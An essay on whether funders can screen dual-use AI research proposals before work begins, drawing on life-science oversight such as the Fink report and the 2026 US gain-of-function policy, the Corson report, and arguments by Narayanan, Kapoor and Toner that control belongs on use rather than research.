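# Screening dual-use AI research before it begins: can general capabilities be judged by purpose?

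## What screening research before it begins involves

Screening dual-use research means examining a proposed project before work starts to judge whether others could use its results to cause serious harm. Funders, universities and laboratories do this at the selection stage, when they decide whether a project starts and on what terms. Life scientists have debated such reviews since the early 2000s, and AI researchers began doing so later. Much AI research produces a method, such as a better way to train a model or find a shape in an image, and this complicates review because a method has more uses than an applicant is likely to list.

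Suppose a team seeks funding to improve how software follows moving objects in video, and gives driverless cars as the purpose. The team may be honest and still describe only a small part of what the method could do. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a 2025 press summary of a study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, mentions robotics, protein design and climate modelling as other uses of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, and most of that work focused on detecting humans. According to Nature Asia, 90 per cent of the papers in a smaller random sample extracted data about people.

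A narrower count by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that work relevant to visual surveillance, such as facial recognition, made up less than 10 per cent of computer-vision research in English-language papers from 2015 to 2019. The two figures are compatible because the first covers papers that take data from pictures of people, while CSET counted only papers on tasks suited to watching them. A reviewer sorting proposals has to make the same choice of definition, which can determine whether a small part of the field or nearly all of it counts as relevant to surveillance.

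### Two meanings of dual use

People often use "dual use" in two senses without distinguishing them. In the older sense, which comes from arms control and export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications. In the other, common in research ethics, dual-use knowledge can serve human welfare or an attack on it. Both senses appear in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US committee's study of how hostile states and groups might misuse biology. Something can easily be dual use in only one sense. Software that schedules ambulances for both hospitals and armies meets the export-control definition even though it is harmless. Using a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner is harmful but has no military application. From here on, "dual use" has its research-ethics meaning and describes research or technology that can serve both beneficial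 and harmful ends.

Taken literally, that definition covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of the kitchen knife, which is used in many crimes although no one blames the manufacturer. They suggest a stricter test, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* raises the same worry for ethics committees, because harms are so hard to predict that almost all research could seem to have dual-use potential.

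Screening is difficult partly because people disagree about what makes something dual-use. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel 2024) sets out three positions. Determinists locate dual use in the object, intentionalists in what a user means to do, and social contextualists in the relations among the people who make the object, pass it on and use it. One of Hähnel's examples is a pattern-recognition algorithm that could pick out military targets or, after some adaptation, cancer cells. A reviewer can work from a list of objects if the danger lies in the object, but should question the applicants if it lies in intentions. Hähnel favours the contextual view, which is probably the most accurate of the three but the hardest to apply before research begins, because most of the context does not exist yet.

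### From a line of work to a product

In arguments about "AI research", people often conflate four things that need different treatment. A research direction is a line of work that many projects pursue, such as genome modelling or automated vulnerability discovery (using software to find security flaws in other software). A project is one team's plan, with a budget and an end date. A successful project may produce a trained model, which in practice is a large file of numbers adjusted during training. A deployed product is that model with an interface, customers and terms of use.

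What people know, what they can control and how hard it is to change course differ between a research direction, a proposed project, a trained model and a deployed product. Nobody owns a research direction. A funder can move its own money elsewhere, but funders in other countries remain, and anyone judging the direction has to guess what it will yield. A project has an owner, who can drop a dataset, add a checkpoint or postpone a phase before work starts. Such changes take little more than rewriting a document, but the reviewer has only a plan to judge. Once a model exists, its makers can test it and may discover abilities that nobody promised. By then they have spent the money, and if they publish the model file, they cannot recall the copies. Deployment provides the best evidence because it shows how people use the product, but by then customers are paying for it and other businesses have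 built on it.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described a general problem with controlling technology. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its social harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why control becomes harder. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in its survival then obstruct the controls that experience has shown to be desirable.

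The dilemma fits software imperfectly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight for every user, even years after launch, but a team that publishes its model file loses that power within an hour. Control over AI often drops at release rather than gradually with age. Other people's actions can also reduce it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 language model whose makers stressed how cheaply others could reproduce it, as a sign that small groups and even individuals can now build what they previously could not.

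Collingridge's remedies for the difficulty of deciding early included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that perform tolerably even when planners have made mistakes, and preferring decisions that people can correct later, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling add that someone who lacks knowledge of a technology may still know about a class of similar decisions. For a funder, that would mean knowing the record of comparable projects. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, goes further and treats the difficulty of governing AI as a reason to put measures early in the research process. He suggests ethics committees, checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plan before they carry it out.

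### What a reviewer can examine and decide

The most obvious way to screen research is by its stated purpose, sorting projects by the use applicants intend. This is easy to do, since applicants write the statement themselves, and it will catch the occasional applicant who openly wants to build something harmful. Williams-Jones (2026) objects in *When Intent Isn’t Enough* that attention to intent misses how harm arises, as research circulates and other people repurpose it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise a further difficulty, which is that developers do not design general-purpose models for any specific purpose. Even an honest applicant can therefore hardly give a useful answer about what such a model is for.

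In an outcome screen, reviewers sort projects by whether they could produce a result on a list of dangerous results, whatever the motive. In a capability screen, they sort projects by how much ability they expect each to add, whatever its purpose. The two methods differ most on general capabilities, which are abilities, such as writing code or reasoning, that improve performance on many unrelated tasks. A project to make models reason better may match nothing on a list of dangerous results and still rank near the top of a capability screen. Both methods depend on forecasts, either of what a project might produce or of how large the improvement will be.

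Data and computing power are easier to assess because applicants usually know before they start which datasets they want and how much computing they can pay for, and a funder can check both against the budget. Each gives some evidence of what a model could learn to do, though neither is harmful in itself.

Screening also covers the people involved. Hähnel's grid pairs well-meaning and malevolent researchers with well-meaning and malevolent outsiders, and he considers the mixed pairings the hard ones. A background check might expose a malevolent researcher inside a respectable institution. It would not help when honest researchers produce something that a stranger later misuses, because the applicants have clean records. Reviewers can still find out who else will have access to the results.

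*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on systems that carry out scientific research, argues that governance should be based on risk rather than discipline, because broad suppression of dual-use knowledge could impede medicine, public health and defensive work. This is an argument against the easier method of sorting by field, in which anything touching biology or computer security gets a second look.

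Reviewers get most of their information from the applicants. *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* (2025) describes the researchers' own assessment of misuse as the best source available to most committees. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI systems that autonomously attack computer networks for testing purposes. In 57 per cent of them the researchers acknowledged dual-use potential, while 15 per cent reported countermeasures. Of the 31 papers with an acknowledgement, nearly half reported no countermeasure of any kind. These were finished papers, not proposals, and some teams may have taken precautions they didn't report. Still, a form that asks applicants whether they have thought about misuse will get a sincere yes from many who have done nothing to prevent it.

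A flag is a decision that a project needs more than routine review, and does not rule the project out. After assessing a project, reviewers can clear it, monitor it more closely or restrain it. Closer monitoring lets a flagged project proceed with extra reporting, checkpoints or tests. Restraint means narrowing or restricting the project (by leaving out one dataset or experiment, say), delaying it until some safeguard exists, or declining it. Outright refusal seems to be uncommon where such reviews exist. The Microbiologist reports that German committees for security-relevant research discussed 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and returned wholly negative votes on nine.

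### The life-science model

Writers who want AI research screened have looked mainly to biology, and to a 2004 National Academies study. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* notes that most people call the study the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. *Module 1.0*, part of a biosecurity course from the Federation of American Scientists, ranks it as the most influential document on the subject since the September 2001 attacks. The committee started from a gap in the rules. Regulations on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment from accidents, but no national or international review body had the authority to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the experiment began.

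The committee recommended review for seven classes of experiment with microbes. In general terms, these are experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful;
- help it spread;
- change the range of species it infects;
- help it escape detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

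Under the Fink report's procedure, researchers would state, on a form they already had to submit, whether they thought the experiment fell into one of the classes. A local biosafety committee, one of about 400 registered with the National Institutes of Health (the main US funder of medical research), would then weigh the benefits against the danger. It could let the work proceed, refuse it if existing guidelines forbade it, or refer it to a national advisory committee and possibly to the director of the Institutes, who could approve or reject it. The Fink report places this review at the start because scientists have often shared the substance of their work with colleagues and at conferences by the time they submit a paper.

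A match with the list leads to a discussion, not a ban, so the list can still be used even though the report's introduction says that the contrast between legitimate research and research that might justifiably face prohibition or tight control "cannot be made a priori, stated in categorical terms, nor confirmed by remote observation". In its conclusions, the National Academies committee preferred better channels between scientists and government to any attempt to identify and prohibit whole areas of research. The committee deliberately kept the list short but expected it to grow. Self-replicating agents looked like the most imminent biological threat, and the committee thought it unwise to project benefits and harms too broadly or too far ahead in such a fast-moving field.

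The US government later turned the idea into policy. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, gives the official 2012 definition on its page *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that, based on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "directly" excludes results that would need years of further research before they could cause harm. The rules of 2012 and 2014 narrowed the scope further, to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The government wrote a new policy in 2024, but an executive order of May 2025 required federal agencies to revise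 or replace it.

The idea of applying this approach to AI has been around for some years. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024), a literature review, records the suggestion of a broader DURC regime and several warnings about dual-use AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis took the seven categories of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which grew out of the Fink report, and wrote a counterpart to each for language models. The board's list overlaps with the Fink committee's but drops weaponisation as a separate category and adds two others, one on making a host population more susceptible and one on creating new agents or reviving extinct ones. For example, the counterpart to the category on the range of hosts a pathogen can infect concerns falling costs, which widen the range of people able to misuse a model.

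A biologist can check whether an experiment matches the original list, but the AI version describes properties of language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on such models as a whole can count as DURC. They do not want to prohibit this research, and their recommendations begin with tests of existing models, a later stage than the selection of proposals. Their conclusion may be a fair warning about the field, but it gives little help to a funder who has forty AI proposals and time to read only four of them closely.

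### Five sample proposals

Five invented proposals show what that funder might find in the pile.

(A) A university group proposes a method that makes any language model (an AI system that interprets and produces text) cheaper to train. It plans to publish the method so that laboratories with small budgets can build their own models.

A biology institute proposes to train a genome model on viruses that infect humans. Such a model learns patterns in genetic sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. The applicants want to help vaccine designers and to predict which new variants deserve attention.

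(C) A security company proposes an agent, an AI program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, to find vulnerabilities in software. The company wants developers to repair them before criminals find them.

An engineering department proposes a system that recognises a person across many cameras, even those that never capture the person's face. The applicants intend it to help find lost children and confused patients in railway stations and hospitals.

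(E) An AI laboratory proposes a system that would automate AI research by suggesting ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The laboratory expects the system to speed up all its other projects, including its work on making AI safer.

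## The view that control belongs on use, not research

A funder could choose among these five proposals on scientific merit alone, without screening them for misuse. It would leave the prevention of harm to people who control how others use the results, such as police forces, email providers and companies that make DNA to order. The best-known defenders of this view, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, accept that criminals will find AI useful, as they do computers. But they doubt that anyone can solve the problem by inspecting the technology instead of what people do with it.

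### Why a proposal looks like the wrong thing to judge

This view rests on the claim that whether an ability does harm depends on who uses it, against what target and in what setting. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, hold that people must "specify a particular context before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. A language model may write an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The only malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. To ensure that the model never helped a phisher, its makers would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

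Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology and politics. Facts about pathogens are already online, and a would-be bioterrorist struggles more with obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions he would ask concern ordinary bioengineering. Propagandists, similarly, don't need to lie. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Even a model that refused to write falsehoods could therefore summarise real news stories for someone who later framed them misleadingly.

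The pair developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. An attacker may use AI to scan social media profiles, pick out employees who have revealed personal details and write each of them a message. Each task has innocent uses. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and that combination appears only in the attacker's own code.

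Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about finished models, but applying their argument to research proposals takes only one short further step. When a team applies for funding, nobody has fixed the user, the target or the setting. A reviewer has only a plan, and so knows even less about eventual harm than the companies that test finished models, whose tests Narayanan and Kapoor consider insufficient. The reviewer will probably react to something else, such as the field or how alarming the abstract sounds.

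Narayanan and Kapoor come close to drawing this conclusion themselves. They borrow Marchant and Stevens's list of four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution operate before harm occurs, liability operates afterwards, and resilience means preparing a society to absorb and recover from harm from any source. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that the approaches that depend on advance judgement suit AI poorly "because of the difficulty of ascertaining risks in advance of deployment".

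They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI because it involves classified abilities and needs a separate analysis.

### A Cold War precedent

American science policy reached a similar position long before modern AI. In the early 1980s, some officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the panel's study as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report.

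The panel found a serious leak of technology to the Soviet Union, but little of it came from universities. It found no documented case in which open scientific communication directly caused any of the damaging losses it examined. Soviet agencies gained more through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries. The panel cautioned that this record did not show that the Soviets were uninterested in universities.

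It then divided university research into three classes. By far the largest consisted of work that should stay completely open. A small amount, such as work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, might need classification, which means making it officially secret. Between them lay a small "gray area" where limited restrictions made sense but secrecy did not. For research to fall outside the open class, it had to involve a technology that met all four of these conditions:

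- the technology is advancing quickly, and little time passes between discovery and application;
- it has direct military applications that someone can identify, or it has both civil and military uses and the research involves production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

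Some microelectronics research met the test. Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made copies of a single immune protein) moved just as fast but offered no military advance that the panel could see. Aerodynamics had obvious military importance but was developing too slowly for the Soviet Union to gain much from it soon. Even in the gray area, the panel recommended nothing harsher than barring citizens of certain countries from working directly on a project and giving the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript and request changes, which it could not require.

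The panel favored openness because American industry could turn new findings into products faster than its rivals, so the country would gain more from open science than it lost through leaks. It called this strategy "security by accomplishment". It added that basic research might lead to applications, often unexpected, 10 or 20 years later, and that anyone trying to control such research would have to restrict wide areas of science.

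Three years later the Reagan administration adopted most of this in NSDD-189, the White House directive titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control of federally funded work, agencies were to classify it, and they could impose no other restrictions except those provided by existing statutes. They had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant, and to check again periodically.

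Universities still rely on this policy. Stanford's guidance page *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025) uses the directive's definition to explain which work is not subject to export rules on sharing technology with foreigners. But an early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum that left officials room to impose further controls.

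This history is a less clear precedent for leaving AI proposals unscreened than it first looks. A funder can apply the Corson panel's four conditions before work starts, and the panel wanted any restrictions written into the research contract so that scientists would know about them in advance. The directive also requires a decision before the award, although it drops the gray area and makes an agency choose between secrecy and openness. Screening proposals at the selection stage is therefore compatible with this tradition, as long as it restricts very few of them.

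It also addressed a different danger. The panel worried about a rival state reading American results, and a country can hope to stay ahead of a rival by innovating faster. It is harder to see how faster innovation would protect a pensioner from a scammer using a cloned voice. The directive's definition of fundamental research also depends on whether scientists usually publish that kind of work, so a university project on training methods can count as fundamental however much it would add to a model's abilities.

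Still, the panel's conditions fit AI surprisingly well. The field moves fast, and a method for training models resembles the production "recipe" that the panel thought most worth protecting. But most open AI research would fail the last condition, because no single country controls it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that many organisations share their code, data and training methods in full.

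### What to do instead of screening

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at the points where attackers use what a model produces. Defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training, all developed to stop human criminals. The defence against biological attack is to control the purchase of materials and equipment. They also want companies that host models to watch for abuse, since hundreds of queries from one account are better evidence of the user's aims than any single request. They would use red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. Outsiders would lead it because developers have little reason to look for the worst problems with their own products.

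In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add the historical case of encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it to hide their communications. The government imposed export controls, proposed built-in access for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A misuse screen might well have flagged research on encryption, and the loss would have been large. The case is somewhat one-sided as evidence because it concerns a technology that turned out well. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

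They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who would not commit the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. This is a reasonable objection to a licensing regime for AI models, but it has less force against a funder. A charity that declines a proposal acts on anticipated harm and burdens honest applicants, but it doesn't forbid the research. Applicants can look for money elsewhere, and funders routinely turn people down for more ordinary reasons.

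Helen Toner of CSET, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar position, though she is more worried about the risks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the idea that governments should therefore keep such models from most people indefinitely.

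Her reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, matching it quickly gets cheaper. A government that wants to follow the most advanced systems can watch a few very large computing centres. But if it wants to stop anyone from obtaining one particular ability, such as helping a novice to disable a power grid, it has to watch more people each year as the necessary equipment becomes cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to monitor anyone who owned enough soil.

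The falling cost also leaves what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone. During this time, people know what attackers will soon have and can prepare. Power grid operators can repair their systems, software companies can build the newest abilities into defensive tools, and health services can stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection. Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release for a limited time and by better forecasting particular dangerous abilities. She warns that none of this may be enough if AI advances very quickly.

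The length of the interval matters a great deal. Toner wrote in 2025 that a task that needs a world-class computing centre can often be done on a good home computer only a couple of years later. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those available to the public at a few months at most. These are different gaps, but a few months is probably too little time for a hospital system to replace its old software. Kapoor and Narayanan take the short gap as a reason to spend more on defence now. It could equally be a reason to start preparing earlier, while the work is still a proposal. A funder who reads that a team intends to automate some step of a cyberattack could let the project proceed and warn those who will have to defend against it. Such information would also improve Toner's forecasting, so the adaptation argument is compatible with closer monitoring, even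 though she offers it as an alternative to restriction.

### Whether a missing context leaves anything to judge

It is hard to deny that harm depends on context, but a reviewer may still learn something about risk from a proposal. Even without knowing who will misuse a method, the reviewer may have some idea of how likely or how serious misuse would be.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty due to missing measurements from uncertainty about an open future. When astronomers estimated in early 2025 that an asteroid had a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, they lacked measurements, and further measurements settled the matter. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is uncertain mostly because the future is open, and more observation will not help much. A research proposal involves both kinds of uncertainty.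 A small experiment might show a reviewer whether a genome model can learn anything useful from a certain dataset, but the reviewer will have to accept uncertainty about whether somebody will decide in five years to abuse the model.

Proponents of this view would probably reply that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. An insurer can price a car policy from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a comparable record nor an exact model, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good argument against putting a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe, but a funder needs only a rough ordering of proposals to pick out the few to read closely.

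Narayanan and Kapoor make such orderings themselves. In 2024 they reported that, compared with existing tools, openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual sexual images. They reached that judgement without needing to know any particular user. They have since become more worried about computer security, and in their 2026 essay they warn that AI may again tip the balance towards attackers and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. An ordering can evidently go out of date within two years, which is a difficulty for a funder whose grants may run longer.

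Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule. They corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has agreed. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, but not all requests for emails. The model lacks the context in both cases, but losing some harmless nude images matters less than losing email. If that reasoning is sound, deciding whether to restrict something when context is missing requires asking how much harmless use the restriction would prevent. A reviewer can at least begin to answer that from a proposal.

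Their position still has a fair defence, because developers who blocked nude images knew what image generators could do and how people were using them, and no reviewer knows as much about a project that hasn't started. This is a reason to screen cautiously, but it doesn't justify skipping the screen. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes a similar middle position on finished models, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

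### Who is left holding the responsibility

A rule that control belongs on use gives everyone earlier in the process an excuse not to consider harms. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build AI products from existing software that many different people have worked on. Under responsible AI guidelines, each engineer is supposed to consider possible harms, but those interviewed often thought such questions were beyond their power or ability to address. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes this finding more bluntly, stating that people accept responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

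The maker of a general-purpose component is best placed to disclaim responsibility for harm, because it can always point to a harmless use and to a customer who chose the harmful one. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies* (2024), Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a technology's other uses should outweigh the harm that some of its uses do. They do not reject this excuse altogether, but identify six factors that determine when it is persuasive.

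Organisations that use AI systems may also be badly placed to control the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why they may not know about risks that others built into a system. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not have noticed the risk, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' components work together. This lack of knowledge matters more for accidents than for deliberate misuse, since a fraudster knows what he is doing. But his victim, such as a bank, may have to defend itself against abilities that only the developers understand.

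Defenders of control on use can reasonably reply that the interviews record what engineers believe about their responsibilities, and that 27 people are too few to establish how common the belief is. Some of the engineers may also be right, since someone who writes a small program for sorting data has little idea where it will end up. Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies which profit from good uses of AI should, morally, bear some of the cost of bad ones, but they concede that the law has no means of making them do so. They are wary of rules that make developers answer for particular uses the developers could not have known about. This worry bears on the EU AI Act, which places some duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

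Under the approach in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the organisation using a system would remain primarily responsible, and others would answer for risks according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. An applicant for research funding would therefore bear little responsibility for a stranger's later crime. But applicants control which data they train on and whether they publish the model file, and it seems fair to ask them about both before the work begins.

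### When the funder already has a use in mind

The argument for controlling use also assumes that research begins without a fixed user or setting. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, give reasons to doubt this for military-funded research. They collected 7,187 documents in which the US Department of Defense invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023, searched and grouped them by computer, and read a selection closely.

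Many calls for basic research mentioned an application, although scientists usually take the term to mean research with no particular application. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" work without specific applications in mind, but also required a connection to long-term national security needs. Another call for basic research concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Some programmes funded basic and applied work together with little apparent distinction. In a 2010 call, DARPA, the department's agency for advanced research, sought a camera that could recognise actions such as a person leaving a building. It specified surveillance missions as the purpose, so applicants could tell that the agency had considered who would use the camera and where.

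Widder and colleagues conclude that labeling work as basic research shields scientists from moral questions about it. Reviewers would therefore do well to read the funder's call as well as the applicant's proposal, since the call may describe the intended use more openly.

Funding calls show what a funder hopes for, not which projects won money or what became of the results, and Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative, not as a full survey. Military use is also not the same as misuse, unless one thinks all military research is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that they excluded military AI from their 2025 essay. The most general reply, which the Corson panel gave, is that research results find unexpected uses over many years. For example, a camera built for soldiers may end up in a care home. This makes a stated use an incomplete guide, but when a funder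 has named a user, a target and a setting, they are still useful information for a reviewer, even if others may appear later.

### The five proposals under this view

A funder who follows this view would support all five sample proposals without a special screen for misuse, and would want others to prepare for the results. The funder would support the cheaper way to train language models because many teams are working on the same problem, although Toner's argument gives some reason to hesitate, since cheaper training leaves less time to prepare defences. For the genome model, the companies that make DNA and the suppliers of dangerous materials would be responsible for the safeguards. The agent that finds software vulnerabilities would be the easiest to approve, provided that those who maintain important software could use it early. For the system that recognises people across cameras, the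 funder would rely on laws about who may operate it, where, and how long they may keep the recordings. This is perhaps the least comfortable case, because the government that writes those laws may also be the customer. The funder would also support the system that automates AI research, but Toner's argument does not imply that she would, because she expressly limits it to misuse and does not extend it to the danger of people losing control of AI or to efforts to track the most advanced systems.

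## The view that narrow dangerous directions can be listed

The case against screening is strongest for abilities as general as writing an email, and much weaker for a plan to make a bird virus spread easily between people. A reviewer can see that such a virus could kill a great many people without knowing who might steal it or why. Supporters of outcome screens start from cases like this. They concede that nobody can sort AI research in general by its purpose, and they would leave nearly all of it alone. But they think reviewers can recognise a few research directions by the results the work could produce.

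Listing dangerous directions only helps a funder if the dangerous part of a field is small, as it seems to be in biology. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report on a workshop of scientists with varied opinions about the riskiest work on pathogens. The participants found that such work makes up a very small fraction of biological research, and that scientists need to study infectious agents to develop treatments. The need for treatments is a reason to keep any list short.

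The US government adopted an outcome screen for biology in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said its first principle is that there are "categories of research too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's article *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

### How the 2026 policy works

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies on dual-use research of concern and the 2017 guidance on pathogens that might cause pandemics. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", in which scientists give a microbe or toxin more dangerous properties. It also bars federal money for life-science research in countries the government lists as of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals abroad.

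The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts. First, the project must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent. These closely follow the categories developed from the Fink report. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Second, the project must be one that could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

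Research can be covered even if the applicant has good intentions. The word "seeks" covers a team that wants one of the seven outcomes, and "substantial risk" extends this to a team that wants a vaccine but might produce a more dangerous virus in the process.

The review has six steps:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, or potentially so, and confirms the answer in writing.
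2. If it may be, the researcher and a committee at the institution, with at least five members who know the life sciences, make a first comparison of risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks these statements and looks for risky projects that the applicants failed to identify.
4. If the agency is considering a flagged project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
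5. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement.
6. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

The government set a lower threshold for review than for prohibition. A project needs review if relevant experts would give a listed outcome a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A project that needs review can go ahead if the team changes the experiment so that it never becomes the prohibited kind, perhaps by replacing a dangerous virus with a harmless relative. The team's plan may also include better locks and computer security, but these cannot make a prohibited experiment fundable.

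If a funded team finds that its work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, it must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The system starts from applicants' own statements, and as a useful check, the national body may audit up to a quarter of those that denied any concern.

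The boundary between review and prohibition is less clear. A legal analysis published by Mondaq calls the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research critical, and advises institutions to develop procedures they can defend. The policy defines "potential" but not "substantial risk", although the difference between the two can determine whether a project is eligible for funding.

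Nobody yet knows how the system will perform. Under NIH's notice announcing the policy to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research that officials had already flagged stays on hold until the agency publishes its own requirements. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for that guidance.

### From a list of pathogens to a test of consequences

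The older rules named 15 agents and toxins, but the new policy can cover any biological agent. The government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. That is slightly misleading, because the new policy drops only the list of pathogens and keeps the list of outcomes. The 2024 policy had already moved in this direction. Its highest-priority category covered experiments that could give a pathogen pandemic potential, whichever pathogen the scientists started with, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025).

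Biologists have good reasons to move away from lists of pathogens. Modern laboratories combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous result can come from parts that aren't on any list. Pannu and colleagues add that a list can give people a false sense of security and make them less alert to new threats.

But lists are easy to use. MITRE (2023), a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, observed that the older policy was easier to implement because it clearly defined which agents and experiments it covered. Anyone can check whether a virus is on a list of fifteen, but judging whether a project could have significant negative consequences for society takes expertise, and experts may disagree.

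ASPR presents the new policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how clear it is. The study examined about 20,100 biomedical papers that mention "gain of function" in the title or abstract. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a longtime colleague of several team members, only 15 of the papers described experiments that met the seven criteria. Nearly three-quarters concerned mutations in human disease and similar subjects, with no microbe involved.

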